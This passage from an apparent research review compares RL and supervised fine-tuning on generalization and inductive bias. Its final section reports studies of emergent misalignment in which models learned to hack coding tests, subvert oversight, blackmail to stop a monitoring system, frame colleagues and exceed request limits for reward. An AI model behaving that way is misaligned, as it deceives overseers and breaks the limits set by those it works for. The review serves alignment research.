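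Later evidence from reasoning models is patchy. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used ciphers whose plain text was random nonsense words. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, often rejected its own decoding because the result looked wrong, and ran out of tokens before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1 decoded the text correctly but failed in all five attempts to encode a nonsense phrase, sometimes after correct working. In four of those attempts, it swapped two neighbouring letters. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts with an explicit strategy helped more with uncommon cipher shifts than with common ones, in a test that included some reasoning models. Neither paper repeats the full comparison by McCoy and colleagues, and a limited search found no paper that does so on the leading models of 2026. Those models may well solve the original tasks almost perfectly, in which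 case token counts would be more informative than accuracy.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* that reasoning models are often worse at inferring hidden rules than models that answer directly. They attribute this to errors that build up over the reasoning steps. Such errors would lower accuracy even if both kinds of model had the same preferences.

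### Eliciting a prior

Some researchers try to estimate a model's expectations as a probability distribution. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often started with a skewed expectation but updated it roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and most of the remaining error came from that initial expectation. A preference measured after a few examples may therefore disappear after many.

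Iterated learning, a method from psychology, is meant to recover the whole prior. For example, the experimenter shows the model ten coin flips and asks for the coin's chance of heads. The experimenter then simulates ten flips of a coin with the model's answer, $\theta_1$, as its chance of heads, shows the model those flips in a new prompt to get $\theta_2$, and so on. If each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior distribution, the sequence $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ eventually follows the model's prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applied the method to GPT-4, with 100 separate chains of answers for each experiment.

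The guarantee depends on the model sampling its answers in proportion to its beliefs. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the alternative, in which a model chooses its answers deterministically. If a model always gives the most probable value, the chain may not settle on its prior. This is a particular problem when comparing a model before and after RL, because RL without a KL penalty can make answers much less varied. The elicited distribution might then change even though the prior did not.

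Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, demonstrate the difference with small models whose prior they controlled. They trained the models from scratch on 9 million simulated games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in a small share $\nu$ of cases the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

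$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, $\pi(k)$ is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If only one attempt remains, switching to the hammer is better once $\pi(k)$ exceeds about 44%. The training games came from a player who switched with probability $\pi(k)$, and the models learned to do the same, switching 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two.

GRPO with a reward for winning changed these figures to 10% and 77%. Read as beliefs, they imply values for $\nu$ of about 2% and 12%, so no single prior fits both. The model had become more decisive, switching less when switching was a bad bet and more when it was a good one. Testing only the first failure would have suggested that RL had strengthened the model's preference for the key, while testing only the second would have suggested the opposite.

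Whether RL taught a model to switch early to the hammer depended on the starting model. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made early switching very rare in the pretraining games, at most one in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned it. RL instead reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. At intermediate levels, runs usually learned to switch on all nine test rules or on none. The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the expected number of groups of sampled attempts with at least one hammer win. About 35 such groups gave an even chance. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch. A preference for the key after RL may therefore mean only that training stopped too soon.

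### Checkpoints of one open model

Developers of some open models publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, so researchers can test RL's contribution directly. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families. Both families went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

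The prompts contain sequences of positions from 1 to 16, each with a label of 0 or 1, and each label has an 8% chance of being flipped. A simple rule gives the label 1 to every position from some threshold upwards. A richer rule gives it only to positions within an interval. Li and colleagues built pairs of prompts that are equally probable under every threshold rule, but only one prompt in each pair groups the exceptions to the threshold rule where an interval would explain them. They then compared the model's predictions for the two prompts at a position where the threshold and interval rules disagree. $\kappa$ is the model's change in log-odds between the two prompts divided by the change an ideal Bayesian predictor would make, so it is 0 for a model that ignores the arrangement of the exceptions and 1 for the ideal predictor.

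With three exceptional positions, all the checkpoints scored between 0.09 and 0.43. An ideal predictor would score above 0.80 even if it initially gave the interval rules a probability of only 0.5%, so a low prior for those rules doesn't explain the weak response. The models mostly treated the exceptions as a sign that the threshold had moved. No stage of fine-tuning changed this pattern, and RLVR didn't change any measure of how the models predicted labels.

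This is the most direct evidence here on whether RL changes the bias of an open model as a learner, and the result is negative. But it covers only one family of artificial rules and only the RLVR stage of these recipes, which trained the models on quite different tasks. RL on tasks that require finding interval rules might have a larger effect.

In small transformers, Li and colleagues also varied the data and the objective separately. Removing the interval rules from further training lowered the models' implied prior for them from 0.25 to about $10^{-7.4}$, whichever objective they used. Replacing the usual log score with an expected reward for correct labels did not change the prior, but it made predictions more extreme, with log-odds eight to ten times as large. The reward was computed as an exact average rather than from sampled answers, so the experiment does not test the effects of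 sampling.

Other checkpoint comparisons do find changes after fine-tuning, but they don't isolate RL. In a preliminary test of four OLMo-3-7B checkpoints, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the model more likely to switch tools after a failure. They could not run their RL experiment on this model because it did not yet play whole games reliably. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models adapt less well to examples in the prompt than their base models, and suggests that strong priors may be one reason. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds that models lose more of this adaptability under greater training pressure. *Spectrum Tuning* measures adaptation by the probability a model assigns to each successive output. This measure also penalizes overconfidence, so an instruction-tuned model could score worse simply because its predictions had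 become too sharp.

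## Matched comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after RL does not show whether SFT on the same problems would have changed it in the same way. Several groups have therefore trained copies of one starting model with each method and tested both on altered or unfamiliar tasks. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* reports the best-known result, that RL generalizes to such tasks better than SFT does. These comparisons are hard to make fair because SFT needs example answers and RL does not, so the outcome always depends partly on where the examples came from.

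### Card games and street directions

Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that handles text and images, on two tasks. One is a card game in which the model sees four cards and must write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The other is a navigation task in which the model follows written directions through city streets. Each task has a text version and an image version.

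"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" tests models on rules that differ from those used in training. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 under the rule in the training prompt, but as 11, 12 and 13 under the rule in the test prompt. In navigation, the model trains with compass directions and then has to use relative turns such as "slightly left". The new card rule is a conflict test because a model that follows the rule in the prompt and a model that always counts a king as 10 do equally well in training but diverge at test time. The paper also tests changes in appearance, from black suits to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

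Both methods started from the same checkpoint, produced by a first round of SFT. The researchers then continued training with either more SFT or PPO, using equal estimated compute in the rule-change tests.

| Test condition | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
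| Navigation in text, relative turns | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, relative turns | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game in images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in images, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card-game figures are shares of games solved, and the figures for relative turns are shares of individual steps that were correct. The last test has only 18 routes, and its figures are consistent with 3, 2 and 14 completed routes, so the apparent loss under SFT is a single route. The paper reports scores under the training rules only as curves. It notes that SFT did not match RL on the image version of the card game even under the training rule, and none of ten further SFT runs with other settings exceeded 30%.

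In the text version of the navigation task, the shared checkpoint already handled relative turns well. SFT destroyed that ability, while RL preserved and improved it. But RL could not restore the ability when it started from a checkpoint so overfitted that it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule. The tendency to follow the rule in the prompt therefore seems to have come from the starting model rather than from RL.

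RL also depended on the initial round of SFT. Without it, every RL run on the text card game failed because the base model wrote long, rambling answers, and the checker could not extract a solution to reward. Chu and colleagues note that other base models may not need this step.

Several things still differed between the two methods. Training on a token takes about $6N$ operations for a model with $N$ parameters, and generating one takes about $2N$. In the card game, RL generated roughly six tokens for each one it trained on, so each trained token cost

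$$6N + 6 \times 2N = 18N.$$

SFT used only $6N$ FLOPs per token, so at equal compute the additional SFT covered about three times as many training tokens as RL, which gave it more opportunity to overfit.

RL also allowed several attempts at each problem, with feedback from a checker between attempts, whereas the SFT examples were single perfect answers with no feedback. With ten attempts, RL raised the text card-game score under the new rule by 5.99 points, but with one attempt it raised the score by only 0.48. When Chu and colleagues tried SFT on transcripts that contained errors and the checker's messages, accuracy under the new rule still fell. They concluded that the cause was SFT itself, not its data. But they tested only one alternative kind of data, and none of their examples contained long written reasoning.

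They report that RL improved the model's ability to recognize the cards in an image, which they describe as a by-product of better generalization. However, the reward in that version subtracted 1.5 for misread cards, so it trained recognition directly.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training on mathematics helps with other tasks. They compared more than 20 published models using a transferability index. For a group of benchmarks $g$, let $\Delta R_g$ be the average gain over the starting model, as a fraction of the starting model's score. The index is then

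$$\mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}.$$

On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, all nine SFT models in the main comparison had a negative index, while four of the five RL models had a positive one. But seven of the SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, and all the RL models started from base models. An instruction-tuned model has more ability to lose on such tasks, so the different starting points may partly explain the pattern.

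Their controlled experiment removes that problem. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, either with SFT on correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B or with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with SFT and to 53.8% with RL. On other reasoning tasks, it rose from 30.2% to 45.3% with SFT and to 51.0% with RL. (The paper gives the RL average as 60.0%, but its four scores average 51.0%.) On the tasks that need little reasoning, accuracy fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with SFT and rose to 53.2% with RL.

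The gap between the RL model and this SFT model varied widely by task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the RL model was ahead by only 1.8 points. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the starting model scored 69.2%, the SFT model 42.3% and the RL model 70.0%. One reason may be that SFT carried the teacher's style of reasoning into tasks that did not need it. When asked for a resignation email, the SFT model produced text full of words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

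The index can mislead when a model improves little in mathematics, because that improvement is its denominator. A second SFT model, trained on solutions without the teacher's extended reasoning, improved little in mathematics but raised its score on one planning benchmark from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of 548%. Its index for other reasoning was therefore 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the RL model, even though the SFT model scored lower on three of the four benchmarks.

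Both methods made about 1.5 passes over the problems, but GRPO used far more compute because it sampled 16 answers to each one. SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher and trained on another model's text, while GRPO trained on the model's own. SFT also moved the output distribution further from the starting model's, in line with the link between forgetting and KL divergence discussed earlier.

### When supervised fine-tuning does generalize

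The strongest reply is *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), in which Ren, Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, the results were much like those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small or negative ones on several other tasks. They then continued training for eight passes.

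Performance first dropped and then recovered. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on GPQA was 41.8% before training, 29.3% after 20 updates, 46.1% after 80 (one pass) and 63.4% after 640. On IFEval, it was 64.2%, 35.6%, 58.2% and 68.4% at the same points. The average GPQA answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 at the low point, then shortened to 9,000. Early in training, the model had learned to reason at the same length as the teacher but often repeated itself without reaching an answer. Huan and colleagues stopped SFT after roughly 140 updates, when a model following this pattern might still have been recovering.

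Repeating training examples improved results, which counts against the idea that SFT simply memorizes. With the same number of updates and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only with sixteen passes at a high learning rate that never decreased.

The data mattered at least as much as the length of training. Ren and colleagues compared several sets of solutions, each with the same number of examples and the same training schedule. The first three sets in this table cover the same mathematics problems. The fourth contains long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

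| Training solutions | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, short and of mixed quality | 74.8% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B's final solutions only | 82.4% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-32B's full reasoning and solutions | 95.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Full reasoning on Countdown | 91.5% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The human-written solutions lowered every score in the table relative to the base model, which by itself would look like strong evidence against SFT. The Countdown result is more surprising, since the game teaches almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned procedures, such as checking and backtracking, that are useful in other tasks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the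 gap between SFT and RL in models that handle images.

Training on the same long solutions did not help Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose score fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA. Its answers stayed very long, and in one example it kept rechecking the same three numbers until it ran out of tokens. A model may need to be fairly capable before it can learn more than the style of such solutions.

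Some declines caused by SFT also remained after eight passes. On IFEval, Granite-4.1-8B-Base fell from 55.2% to 42.3% and did not recover. Safety worsened in all three models that Ren and colleagues tested for it. On 300 harmful requests, Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% before training and 53.7% after SFT on the long reasoning. Training on the final solutions alone raised the rate only to 23.3%, so the increase came mainly from the reasoning text. The models often generated a justification before complying, for instance that the request was for educational purposes.

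Ren and colleagues also trained the base model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, including 95.1% against 86.6% on MATH-500 and 66.0% against 19.7% on AIME 2024. Results on general tasks were mixed, and Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is better in general. Their GRPO runs were probably weak, since Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 with GRPO from the same base model. The comparison did not include the safety test, so it is no evidence that RL would have avoided the decline in safety.

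### Equal scores from two rewards

Two models can also earn the same score on the trained task but behave quite differently elsewhere, even when both were trained with RL. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) made false conjectures by removing one hypothesis from each of a set of true theorems in undergraduate mathematics. The model had to find a counterexample, an object that satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion, and a program checked each condition. The model could also answer "NONE", but this was never correct in training because every training conjecture was false.

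Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 counterexamples, then ran GRPO twice from the resulting checkpoint, once with a dense reward that gave partial credit and once with a sparse reward that depended mainly on whether the conclusion failed.

| Answer to a false conjecture | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| Conclusion fails, but so does a remaining hypothesis | 0.75 to just under 1.00 | 1 |
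| All remaining hypotheses hold, but so does the conclusion | 0.35 | 0 |
| "NONE" | −0.20 | 0 |
| Expression that the program cannot run | About −1 | −1 |

On 201 new conjectures, the success fractions were 0.502 with the dense reward and 0.497 with the sparse one, a difference of one problem. The sparse-reward model answered "NONE" more often, on 10% of the conjectures compared with 2% for the dense-reward model. The dense-reward model more often failed by giving an object that satisfied both the hypotheses and the conclusion, which does not disprove a conjecture.

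The difference was much larger on 347 true theorems, which have no counterexample. With the prompt format used in training, the model recognized 27% of them as true before fine-tuning and none after SFT. Across four runs, it averaged 33% with the dense reward and 66% with the sparse one. When asked explicitly whether the theorem was true, it averaged 71% with the dense reward and 75% with the sparse one, and which reward did better varied between runs. The difference is therefore robust only for prompts like those used in training.

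Zouak and colleagues blame the dense reward's partial credit, which rewards a bad attempt more than abstaining. This is plausible, but the two rewards also differ in a 0.10 bonus for correct format and a 0.30 penalty for "NONE". If they had removed only the partial credit, a wrong but readable counterexample would still have received 0.10 and "NONE" −0.20, so we can't determine from the experiment which term was responsible.

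The difference in abstention is also not a clear case of inductive bias, because the rewards gave different incentives. Even the sparse reward could favour "NONE". If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and produces an expression that won't run with probability $e$, its expected reward is $p - e$. The reward for "NONE" is 0, which is higher whenever $e$ exceeds $p$. After SFT, 18% of the model's answers did not run, and on hard conjectures $e$ may well have been larger than $p$.

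The sparse reward ignored the remaining hypotheses, so an object that violated one of them earned as much as a valid counterexample. After SFT, about 85% of the answers that made the conclusion fail also satisfied every hypothesis, compared with 84% after sparse-reward RL. These runs included a KL penalty, and the KL-penalised optimum would leave the relative shares of equally rewarded answers unchanged. The sample is small, but the preference for valid counterexamples probably came from the starting model.

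### How much of the gap belongs to RL

None of the comparisons between SFT and RL held everything else equal. The comparison of the two rewards came closest, but both of its models were trained with RL.

| Comparison | Prompts | Starting model | Amount of training | Accuracy on the trained task | Main remaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: SFT and PPO | Same tasks, but PPO prompts included earlier attempts and feedback | Equal | Equal estimated compute in the rule-change tests, more training tokens for SFT | Not equal in the image card game | Expert answers for SFT, the model's own attempts for PPO |
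| Huan and colleagues: SFT and GRPO | Equal | Equal | About 1.5 passes each, unequal compute | Close (49.8% and 53.8%) | Another model's solutions for SFT, different learning rates |
| Ren and colleagues: SFT and GRPO | Same problems | Equal | 640 updates each, unequal compute | Not equal (95.1% and 86.6% on MATH-500) | Another model's solutions for SFT, a format reward for GRPO |
| Zouak and colleagues: SFT and GRPO | Not equal (1,000 and 3,506) | Not equal, since GRPO continued from SFT | Under five minutes and about nine hours | Not equal (35% and 50%) | Fixed examples for SFT, a checker's reward for GRPO |
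| Zouak and colleagues: dense and sparse rewards | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal (50.2% and 49.7%) | Partial credit, format bonus and penalty for "NONE" |

The choice of SFT data can produce a gap as large as the gaps these studies attribute to the training method. Changing only the solutions to the same mathematics problems raised the SFT score on GPQA by 25 points, from 38.4% to 63.3%, while RL's lead over SFT on that benchmark was 1.8 points in the experiment by Huan and colleagues. Their much larger gap on instruction following also looks less fundamental, because when Ren and colleagues trained the same base model for longer, it ended above its original IFEval score.

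Part of the gap may come from scoring. Huan and colleagues report that SFT lowered accuracy on HaluEval, a set of yes-or-no questions about false statements, from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing would score far higher than 2.3%, which suggests that many answers were in the wrong format. Ren and colleagues, however, found that accuracy rose from 54.7% to 76.0% after one pass of similar training.

Chu and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because SFT lost an ability that RL kept from the same checkpoint. Even so, RL trained on the model's own attempts and SFT on answers from another source, so on-policy data could explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments support that explanation, but they tested the loss of old abilities, not whether on-policy data also helps a model apply what it has learned to a new rule.

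The studies give little reason to think that RL's update rule produces better generalization on reasoning tasks. RL does seem better at preserving what the starting model could already do, at least compared with SFT on answers from another source, and the most likely cause is on-policy data. No one yet knows how much of this advantage comes from the data and how much from the update rule. A direct test would add a third group to the card-game experiment, trained with SFT on correct answers sampled from the shared checkpoint. If that group followed the new card values as well as the RL group did, the advantage would come from the data. If it kept counting kings as 10, more of the advantage would be due to RL.

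## Whether narrow rewards change a model's broader conduct

Training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour in unrelated conversations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. A model could fit their training examples equally well by writing insecure code but otherwise behaving normally, or by behaving badly everywhere. Which of these it learns depends on its inductive bias. The same ambiguity arises when a reward covers only one kind of task.

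### Rewarding bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used RL to produce emergent misalignment. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and a "helpful-only" version of it that had no safety training. A language model graded the answers and rewarded inaccurate ones in one of four subjects: code, health, law or car maintenance. In control runs, it rewarded accurate answers.

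They then asked each model 44 general questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Merely wanting more power did not count. (Almost a quarter of the questions were about health, so the test was not entirely off-topic for the models trained on health advice.)

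Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training went on, substantially so in many of the subject areas. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues reported results from the latest checkpoint at which fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent, which leaves out the most heavily trained models.

In the earlier SFT experiments, the training examples came from a model instructed to be wrong, and its text might have given the new model a malicious character. The RL grader supplied only a number, so Wang and colleagues take the broad misalignment that still followed as a sign that such behavior is "easy to specify" and perhaps already represented in the model. The models' written reasoning fits that view. When planning an answer, the original o3-mini often referred to itself as ChatGPT, whereas models rewarded for inaccurate advice more often took on another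 character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

The reward may have favoured villainous personas directly, though. RL reinforces the reasoning in a successful sample along with the answer, and a model that reasons as a villain may be more likely to give the wrong answer that the grader rewards. In that case, the persona increased the model's reward in training, and inductive bias explains only why it spread to other subjects.

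After RL, the helpful-only model was substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, but SFT on bad advice produced no such difference between two versions of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more for on-policy methods such as RL. This is plausible, since RL can only reinforce what the model samples, but the RL and SFT comparisons used different models.

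### Learning to cheat on coding tests

Few developers would deliberately reward bad advice, but models can earn many coding rewards by cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks where they could pass the tests without solving the problem. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to exploit the tests also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and try to subvert oversight.

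How far the misconduct spread depended on how the training prompt described the task. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt presents the exploit as acceptable. (This is unrelated to the inoculation of training data in the RoBERTa experiments.) The Anthropic models trained this way still cheated, but did not become broadly misaligned. The same tests determined the reward with and without inoculation prompting, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference.

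Jose and Stastny reproduced both results in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They ran GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. They measured misalignment with a ten-component score based on simulated conversations and two scenarios, one in which the model could blackmail someone to prevent the use of a monitoring system and one in which it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Five runs without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while models trained with one scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat and then levelled off.

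In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in four open models from the OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS families and found it much less consistent. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits, even with an instruction not to use them. In that setting, the most misaligned runs had average misalignment rates of only 4% to 6.4% across six tests, and GPT-OSS-120B barely changed. In another setting, the models learned about the exploits from synthetic documents before RL, and one OLMo 7B run averaged 12.8%. That run framed a colleague in 65% of attempts on one test but averaged 2.4% on the other five, which looks more like a specific weakness than a general change of character.

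Golechha and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. With a stronger penalty, models more often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, which the researchers suggest may have limited the spread of misalignment. Jose and Stastny note that this group found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, although there was so little misalignment to prevent that a benefit would have been hard to detect.

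One explanation for inoculation is that permission makes cheating consistent with an obedient assistant rather than a deceptive one. Another possibility is that the model ties the bad behaviour to features of the training prompt and shows it only when those features reappear. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues in its subtitle that common interventions can hide misalignment behind contextual triggers in this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites earlier work on supervised fine-tuning in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. A low score on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't show that the model never learned the broader behaviour.

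### Rewarding good conduct

RL can also spread good behaviour. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, and each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. They made up 5% of the data in an RL run, and the rest was ordinary RL data. A baseline model was trained with the same compute on ordinary RL data alone.

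On held-out conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The researchers then compared the models on 53 independently built tests of deception, reward hacking, safety, health advice and related topics. The trained model did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. Thirty gains and three losses were statistically significant.

In a narrower run, the additional conversations were all about health. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points over all 19. On impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. On a misalignment test based on the work of Betley and colleagues, the difference was small and not significant (0.877 against 0.840). The reward scored traits, such as honesty, that tests in other subjects also measure. Jagadeesh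 and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis. Their result is clearer evidence that a rewarded trait carries over to other subjects than it is that rewarding one trait produces others.

To test whether the conversations themselves caused the improvement, the researchers also trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. Because the prompts were identical, this is good evidence that the reward mattered.

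Other explanations may account for part of the gain. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when only requests that both models answered were counted. The average gain was smaller, 3.6 points, on 16 tests built from real user data, where a model is less likely to notice that it is being tested. The trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software-engineering benchmark, so better judgement or knowledge may have helped on some alignment tests. The error bars cover variation between test samples but not between repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would change with another seed.

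Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to prompt the models into harmful behaviour. A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trained model's average fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to give careful medical advice improved both models by about the same amount, so the trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

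They also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Here the comparison was with a model that had not yet gone through RL:

| Test | Fall in score without RL | Fall in score after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about the model's alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

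The trained model learned to give worse health advice, as intended, but its other conduct worsened much less than the comparison model's. The researchers point out that the comparison model had no RL, so any long RL run might have had the same protective effect. A baseline trained with ordinary RL would have shown whether it does.

### Dispositions set before RL

Developers could instead try to instil good dispositions before RL begins. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this with midtraining, a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning. One copy of a model about the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems chose to behave well. A second copy trained on documents in which they behaved badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but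 no safety training.

The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations. But on most of the chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored similarly, and on one the copy trained on bad examples did better. Both scored at least as high on the chat tests as the copy without midtraining. When the three copies were tested as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more salient to a model, whatever lesson the documents teach.

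Scores on all the chat tests except one about blackmail improved during RL, although the reward did not measure conduct. The improvement might come from a change in the model's preferences or from better reasoning. Each condition was run only once, so small differences between the models are unreliable.

Jose and Stastny asked whether training on documents could replace the inoculation prompt. They trained Llama on 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training tasks. Afterwards, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and rated its own cheating more positively. Yet after RL its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, higher than in any of the five runs without documents or an inoculation prompt. The documents had already increased misalignment on one test before RL, but the result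 held when the researchers excluded that test.

The same technique worked when the documents introduced a new association. Another 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After RL had taught the model to cheat, it gave reasons based on consequences more often when answering ethical questions, whereas RL without the documents had little effect on those answers. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add an association but do not easily override one from pretraining, at least at this scale and in this one model.

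The documents changed the model's out-of-distribution preference, since it expressed a new attitude when asked, but they did not change its bias as a learner in the intended direction. Asking a model about its values before RL may therefore be a poor way to predict what it will learn from RL.

### When faulty rewards have limited effects

An imperfect reward does not always lead to more exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 small programming tasks. One arm used the original tests, about three per task, which sometimes pass a wrong program. The other used a replacement set with about 105 tests per task. Each arm had five seeds and 400 training steps.

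On new tasks, the arm with the larger test sets did only 0.20 points better. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models also stayed within the margin. Five seeds are too few to detect small differences reliably, so the faulty tests may still have had an effect.

The faulty tests rewarded some wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups in which at least one answer passed the original tests, every passing answer failed the larger test set. But the share of rewarded answers that failed the larger set did not grow. Among the wrong programs that the original tests accepted, the untrained models produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models for 9 of the 11 most persistent errors. Zhang therefore thinks it more likely that RL selected existing errors than that it taught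 the models to exploit the tests.

The experiment measured programming ability, not broader conduct. The wrong programs also looked like honest attempts, so if emergent misalignment depends on the model treating its behaviour as cheating, as the inoculation results suggest, these errors might not cause it even in a much longer run.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model tasks in which breaking an explicit rule earned more reward than following it could. In one workflow, the instructions limited the number of requests to an outside service, but exceeding the limit let the model complete more work. The model could always reach the basic goal within the rules. GRPO with a reward for completed work raised the rate of violations that let the model complete more work on this workflow from 12.5% to 70.8%. The trained model also completed more work than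 before when the instructions permitted the additional requests, so an ordinary performance test would have shown only improvement.

The increase in violations follows directly from the reward, so it alone does not show an inductive bias. In a separate experiment, a violation could raise the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks, yet the violation rate still reached 97.9% after 128 updates.

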